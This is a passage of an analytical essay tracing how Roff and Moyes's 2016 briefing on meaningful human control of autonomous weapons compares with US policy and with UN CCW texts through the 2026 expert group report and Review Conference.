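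The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) fears the opposite danger, that a strict requirement of control could weaken the protection civilians already have. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, she welcomes the principle, and even its vagueness, because governments can agree on a broad standard first and give it content through practice later. Like UNIDIR, she points out that the law already contains vague terms. For example, governments have disagreed in good faith about whether landmines that deactivate themselves are "by nature indiscriminate". But she insists that no interpretation of meaningful human control may undercut the duties of distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions.

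Crootof mainly criticizes the minimum conditions that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of experts, proposed in 2014. Commanders would need full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate about the target and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Crootof objects that these conditions would outlaw many established weapons. She compares a precision-guided munition with a bomber that has a human pilot. The bomber may offer more human control, but in many cases the munition puts fewer soldiers and civilians at risk, and she would reject any definition of meaningful human control that favored the bomber.

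This objection applies less to Roff and Moyes because they ask for sufficient information and a *potential* for intervention. But their ban on passing from one attack to another could conflict with Crootof's floor if a weapon chose its next target more accurately than the available crew, and they make no exception for that case. In her later essay for CERL, Roff calls it illogical to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate system just because a person fired the mortar.

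### The American formula

The United States prefers the wording of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon issued this directive in 2012 and, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, reissued it on 25 January 2023. It does not apply to mines, unguided munitions or cyber capabilities.

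Besides using a different adjective, the formula requires designers to make judgment possible, whereas Roff and Moyes require a commander to exercise it. It also refers to "the use of force" without specifying how often anyone has to judge, so American officials could approve weapon B if they thought one decision every twelve hours appropriate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the Pentagon distinguishes semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons by how much control an operator has. These categories wouldn't separate the two missions either, because without a supervisor, A and B are both autonomous.

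Roff addressed the American position in *Meaningful Human Control or Appropriate Human Judgment?*, a paper for the CCW's review conference in December 2016. She recalls in a later essay for CERL that she argued the two phrases mean essentially the same thing. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual places the duties of distinction and proportionality on people, not weapons, as she and Moyes had. American doctrine also distinguishes *positive control*, which ensures that people carry out authorised instructions, from *negative control*, which prevents unauthorised use. Roff found that a commander's legal obligations correspond to both. She describes human control as the rules and processes through which people authorise force and delegate tasks, and says it has never meant physical control over a weapon in flight.

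Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016) summarises the same paper with a different emphasis. If the law requires people to make the decisions about distinction, proportionality and precaution, deployment must be seriously limited. Systems that can learn would be unacceptable, because commanders would struggle to know their likely effects. The two accounts are compatible only if "appropriate" is read strictly, and American officials had not committed themselves to such limits by choosing that word. Roff also admits that the hard question is how much authority a commander may delegate, and neither phrase specifies this.

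The United States is now revising its policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The president signed the memorandum on 5 June, making the deadline 3 September. It calls for AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also keeps commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. Several of these requirements resemble Roff and Moyes's elements, but they apply to AI systems in general, and the memorandum sets none for individual attacks.

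A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid update if it shortened testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee had meanwhile endorsed a draft defence bill that would put the existing formula into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". That wording is closer to Roff and Moyes than the directive's is, because it covers what people do as well as what a design allows.

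The Pentagon missed its deadline. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon had still not released the new version in late September. The Pentagon is also preparing to use many more unmanned systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, which should begin operating by October 2027.

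### Who answers for an unlawful strike

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be liable for crimes that she failed to prevent or punish, but only if she had effective control over the people who committed them. Holding her liable for the crimes of people outside her control would be strict liability, meaning liability without fault. If she ordered the crime, she is also responsible for the order. Roff and Moyes want to apply this framework to autonomous weapons, and they insist on treating the weapons as tools, so that the person who controls an attack is responsible for it. They argue that many puzzles about accountability arise because people start to treat the machine as a moral or legal agent.

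The framework of command responsibility does not fit tools perfectly, because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a tool can neither be a subordinate nor commit a crime. The principle that blame depends on control still applies. Roff and Moyes accept that the existing framework may be insufficient, and suggest refining commanders' duties with ideas such as strict liability, recklessness and dereliction of duty.

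Roff and Moyes also mention an unpublished paper in which Roff compares advanced autonomous weapons, for the near term, with the marine mammals that navies use to detect divers and locate mines. A dolphin is not a legal agent, and its handler does not direct every movement, but a commander who fails to train or care for it properly may be guilty of dereliction of duty. By the same reasoning, investigators could blame a commander for preparing a weapon carelessly even when nobody could have predicted the particular act. However, the commander would be punished for the neglect rather than for the deaths that followed, so the punishment could fall well short of the harm, which Roff and Moyes say sanctions must match.

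Some critics foresee an "accountability gap", in which an autonomous weapon does something terrible and no person can adequately answer for it. Human Rights Watch argued in its April 2016 memorandum that a duty of meaningful human control would avoid the gap. Crootof disagrees, because a trained and well-informed operator might launch a thoroughly tested weapon that still behaves unexpectedly and commits what would be a serious violation of the law. Investigators could identify who was in control, but international criminal law, as she describes it, requires wilful action, and nobody would have acted wilfully.

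If the commander of the invented weapon B launched it knowing that it would meet some 240 civilian vehicles, she could hardly call the deaths an accident. Weapon A's commander might check the area, find it clear, and still hit a farm truck that arrived ten minutes later. She would have satisfied all four elements and committed no crime. Roff and Moyes are right that requiring control makes it easier to identify who is responsible, but it does not guarantee that a court can convict anyone.

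Crootof proposes a system of "war torts", under which states would be liable for serious violations and victims could receive compensation. Liability would not depend on finding a guilty commander, so the system could cover the strike on the farm truck if that strike counted as a serious violation. It would not cover ordinary accidents of war.

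## Checking how much of the briefing reached the UN texts, 2016 to 2026

Direct citations, shared wording in the UN texts, or governments adopting its position could show that Roff and Moyes's briefing influenced the UN talks. Citations are the clearest evidence. Shared wording and shared positions are weaker evidence because drafters may have drawn on a common source, and governments can reach the same position for their own reasons.

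Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and 18 delegations were using it by 2015. Its continued use is therefore little evidence of the 2016 briefing's influence, even though the ICRC urged states to preserve such control in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), published on 18 November. To credit the briefing, one would need to find something in the UN texts that it added, such as the qualities of the technology, the potential for intervention, or the argument that orders above the tactical level do not amount to control.

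There is little evidence that the UN texts cite the briefing directly. The draft elements that states negotiated cite no outside work, and such texts seldom do. Working papers and research reports have footnotes, but nobody seems to have published a count of how often they cite the briefing. According to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), 15 delegations gave their first reactions to a revised draft on 3 September 2026, and none mentioned Roff, Moyes or Article 36. This proves little either way, because diplomats rarely name their reading in such speeches. The case for influence therefore depends mostly on similarities in wording and positions.

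### From the first expert group to the 2023 report

Roff and Moyes wrote their briefing for the April 2016 meeting, which settled on the phrase "appropriate human involvement" and recommended a formal expert group. CCW members set up the Group of Governmental Experts that December. Roff and Moyes had wanted governments to accept a requirement of human control before working out its content, but CCW members asked the group only to explore options.

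In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, and two are close to the briefing's position. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. The other is that "human-machine interaction" should ensure compliance with the law, and that its quality and extent depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. Neither principle mentions meaningful human control or individual attacks. "Interaction" is also a much weaker word than "control", since it covers an operator who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on.

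SIPRI and the ICRC were more specific in their 2020 report, which grouped the means of control into limits on the weapon (its targets, area and running time), limits on the environment (such as keeping civilians away) and arrangements for people to supervise and intervene. Like Roff and Moyes, they were concerned with human decisions in specific attacks. Boulanin, a co-author, had counted the delegations using Article 36's phrase in 2015, so he at least knew the debate that the briefing came from. But the ICRC's own work is a more obvious source for the report's practical limits, because it had already described such limits on missile defences in 2016.

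Those limits later appeared in the diplomatic texts. The ICRC recommended in 2021 that states restrict the targets, duration, geographical scope and scale of autonomous weapons. In its 2023 report, the Group of Governmental Experts listed nearly identical restrictions as ways to comply with the law.

### Why "meaningful" gave way to "context-appropriate"

CCW members asked the group in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a rolling text in 2024, and delegations worked on it until September 2026. The text used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for the human role.

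This phrase combines wording from both sides. The United States preferred "appropriate" and "judgment", while campaigners, the ICRC and many governments wanted "control". Any member of the body can block a text, so a chair who wanted agreement had reason to use both "judgment" and "control". "Meaningful" was probably harder to accept because campaigners had made it part of their case for new law. "Context-appropriate" also lets the required level of control vary, as the 2019 principles had already allowed, for example between a ship's missile defences at sea and a weapon searching a town.

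The UN texts kept the word "control" but not "meaningful", which Moyes had preferred in 2016 partly because, unlike "appropriate", it does not depend on context.

Delegations accepted the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. They were still debating its meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), and in den Bosch had written a background paper on it that year. Russia's delegate described human control as important for compliance with the law, according to the transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods. Under that approach, a government could call almost any arrangement control.

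### The briefing beside the rolling text

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the version of 18 December 2025. Delegations had agreed to its wording only provisionally, on the understanding that no part would be final until the whole text was.

| Roff and Moyes, 2016 | Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | How close they are |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | Bans use if effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires; calls for realistic testing and understandable interfaces | Close on prediction; no general standard of reliability, and nothing on querying a system's reasoning |
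| Accurate information for the user | Commanders and operators should understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects | Close on the weapon; no explicit demand for current information about the target area |
| Timely human action and potential for intervention | Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation; no significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | Partial; an automatic cut-off can replace human intervention, and no rule requires a launch while information is fresh |
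| Accountability to a certain standard | Responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines"; a responsible chain of command; investigation of incidents | Close, though with no standard for sanctions and no explicit duty on manufacturers |
| Human control over each individual attack | Limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of autonomous engagements | Partial; one decision may cover many engagements |

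The rolling text also contains the first step of Roff and Moyes's legal argument, that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". It recommends that states ensure a human assesses the legal obligations, but does not specify that a human should do so for each attack.

The legal force of these provisions varies. The text prohibits using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. But it says only that states "should" take most of the measures in the table, including deactivation and limits on scale, whereas Roff and Moyes wanted a requirement.

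Even where the UN texts closely match the briefing, another source is usually more likely. The sentence on responsibility and machines repeats the 2019 principle, and the limits on duration and area follow the group's own 2023 report. The 2012 American directive already called for interfaces that trained operators could readily understand and for measures against "unintended engagements", both of which appear in the rolling text. The briefing's more distinctive ideas, such as graceful degradation and human judgement at the tactical level, are missing from the rolling text.

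Weapon B, an invented example that hunts armoured vehicles over 2,000 square kilometres for 12 hours, shows what the weaker attack-level limit would permit. Its mission is already limited in time, area and type of target, so if its commander also capped the number of strikes, she would have limited the scale in every way the text lists. She would still have to show that she could "adequately" anticipate and control the effects. She can forecast only the rough total of civilian vehicles the weapon will encounter, and the text does not specify whether that is adequate. She would fail Roff and Moyes's rule because nobody would have judged the individual attacks.

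### The September 2026 report

During 2026 the draft moved closer to the briefing, then away from it again. Paragraph 39(c) of the summer draft report required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, none of which the December text had named. The first two appear in the briefing's list of qualities, though by then they were common terms in military AI policy. Traceability and explainability overlap with what Roff and Moyes called transparency.

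On 3 September, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch presented a revised draft. He acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms in paragraph 39 as agreed terms of international humanitarian law, or did not think everyone interpreted them the same way. He kept the paragraph because many delegations valued it, and added an explanation of the terms.

He also removed a paragraph on the manufacture and acquisition of weapons, because some delegations rejected the treaty word "shall" and "should" might have weakened existing obligations. The paragraph had set a restriction before hostilities, the stage at which Roff and Moyes wanted control to begin. In another change, he replaced a demand that people understand the weapon with one that they *can* understand it, on the grounds that understanding itself is difficult to ensure. This small change significantly weakens the second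 element, because a commander could meet the new demand without ever reading the manual.

Most delegations that spoke were ready, or nearly ready, to accept the draft. The American delegate said it seemed to satisfy two of his three tests, and he called the remaining work on how it stated the law a technical exercise. The next day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that opposition from the two countries had put agreement in doubt. The group adopted its report that evening.

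The Washington Post gave an account of the final hours on 26 September. According to Yu's summary, American and Russian diplomats intensively revised the text in the last 15 hours. They removed the requirement that systems operate in a "predictable and reliable" way, the requirement for human review before attacks on targets selected by AI, and provisions on ethical considerations. Each country brought about ten legal experts to a closed meeting, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

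The newspaper relied on three anonymous sources but had also reviewed documents, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, 谭's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Austria publicly supported part of the account. Its delegate told the conference's preparatory committee, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were gone.

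These deletions affected the first element and the rule closest to the briefing's central demand, since a person who reviews each target before an attack has something like control over it. Some of the deletions may have had a legal reason, because "predictable" and "reliable" are not established tests in the law of war. But the White House had called for reliable and controllable AI systems in June, and the Post noted that the deleted clauses resembled parts of the Pentagon's 2023 directive. The United States seems to have objected more to accepting the standards in an international text than to the standards themselves.

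The adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, still contains a substantial set of elements. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results, without intervention by a human operating the system. In den Bosch told the preparatory committee that the report also affirms that humanitarian law applies. He said it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with that law, and includes measures on responsibility and accountability. The report's measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

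In December the phrase was "human judgement and control", in which "human" could apply to both nouns. Just before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate referred to "control and human judgment", according to the UN transcript. Later, in den Bosch used the same order. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegations to attach "human" to both words. Read literally, "control and human judgment" leaves open whether the control has to be human. Roff and Moyes left the same gap when they allowed "another system" to intervene.

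Türkiye also stated for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. Roff and Moyes never asked for constant control, but they wanted a rule that settled questions that existing law does not clearly settle. According to a UN transcript, another delegation had defended human control during the negotiations on grounds similar to theirs, arguing that without it investigators could not determine who was legally responsible for a violation.

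In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari calls the formula in paragraph 25 a mixed success. Earlier drafts had covered only components functionally integrated with a weapon. Sari argues that the looser wording might cover any sensor or computer capable of contributing to an autonomous attack, and that states might then have to review such equipment as part of a weapon.

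In den Bosch's explanation of the paragraph is closer to the briefing. He distinguished between a specific group of targets chosen by the personnel behind an attack, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets within which the system picks the objects. A weapon still falls within the characterisation if personnel set only the class. Weapons A and B from the worked example are therefore covered, because they search for a class, armoured vehicles. Article 36 had argued in 2013, with its example of the tractor and the school bus, that choosing a category is different from choosing a target. In den Bosch's distinction helps decide which weapons the elements cover, but it does not prohibit their use.

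### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. Governments that wanted a treaty thought the report was good enough to build on. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) agreed but criticized the report for not reflecting all the progress made.

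*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) reports that by September more than 70 states accepted the group's elements as a basis for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among them. Midway through the conference, the campaign counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). These figures measure support for a treaty, not for Roff and Moyes's rule, since a government can want binding law without wanting a human to judge every attack.

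Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

Russia and the United States resisted, both arguing that existing law is enough. Russia's delegate had told the preparatory committee that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Türkiye had also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Yu reports that Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch explained American policy by saying that the United States prefers voluntary guidelines when it wants to preserve a military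 and technological lead.

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening delegations had put the operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning it was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's head of delegation was said to have no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Russia reportedly objected to all of those words, and they were gone by half past three.

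Just before five, members agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) quotes the Guardian as saying that it "may not carry any legal obligations". The mandate leaves both the instrument's legal force and its content open. When delegates meet again in 2027, supporters of a treaty can still propose a binding protocol with a rule on individual attacks, but any member can block it. Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, as Canada and Norway did for landmines and cluster munitions.
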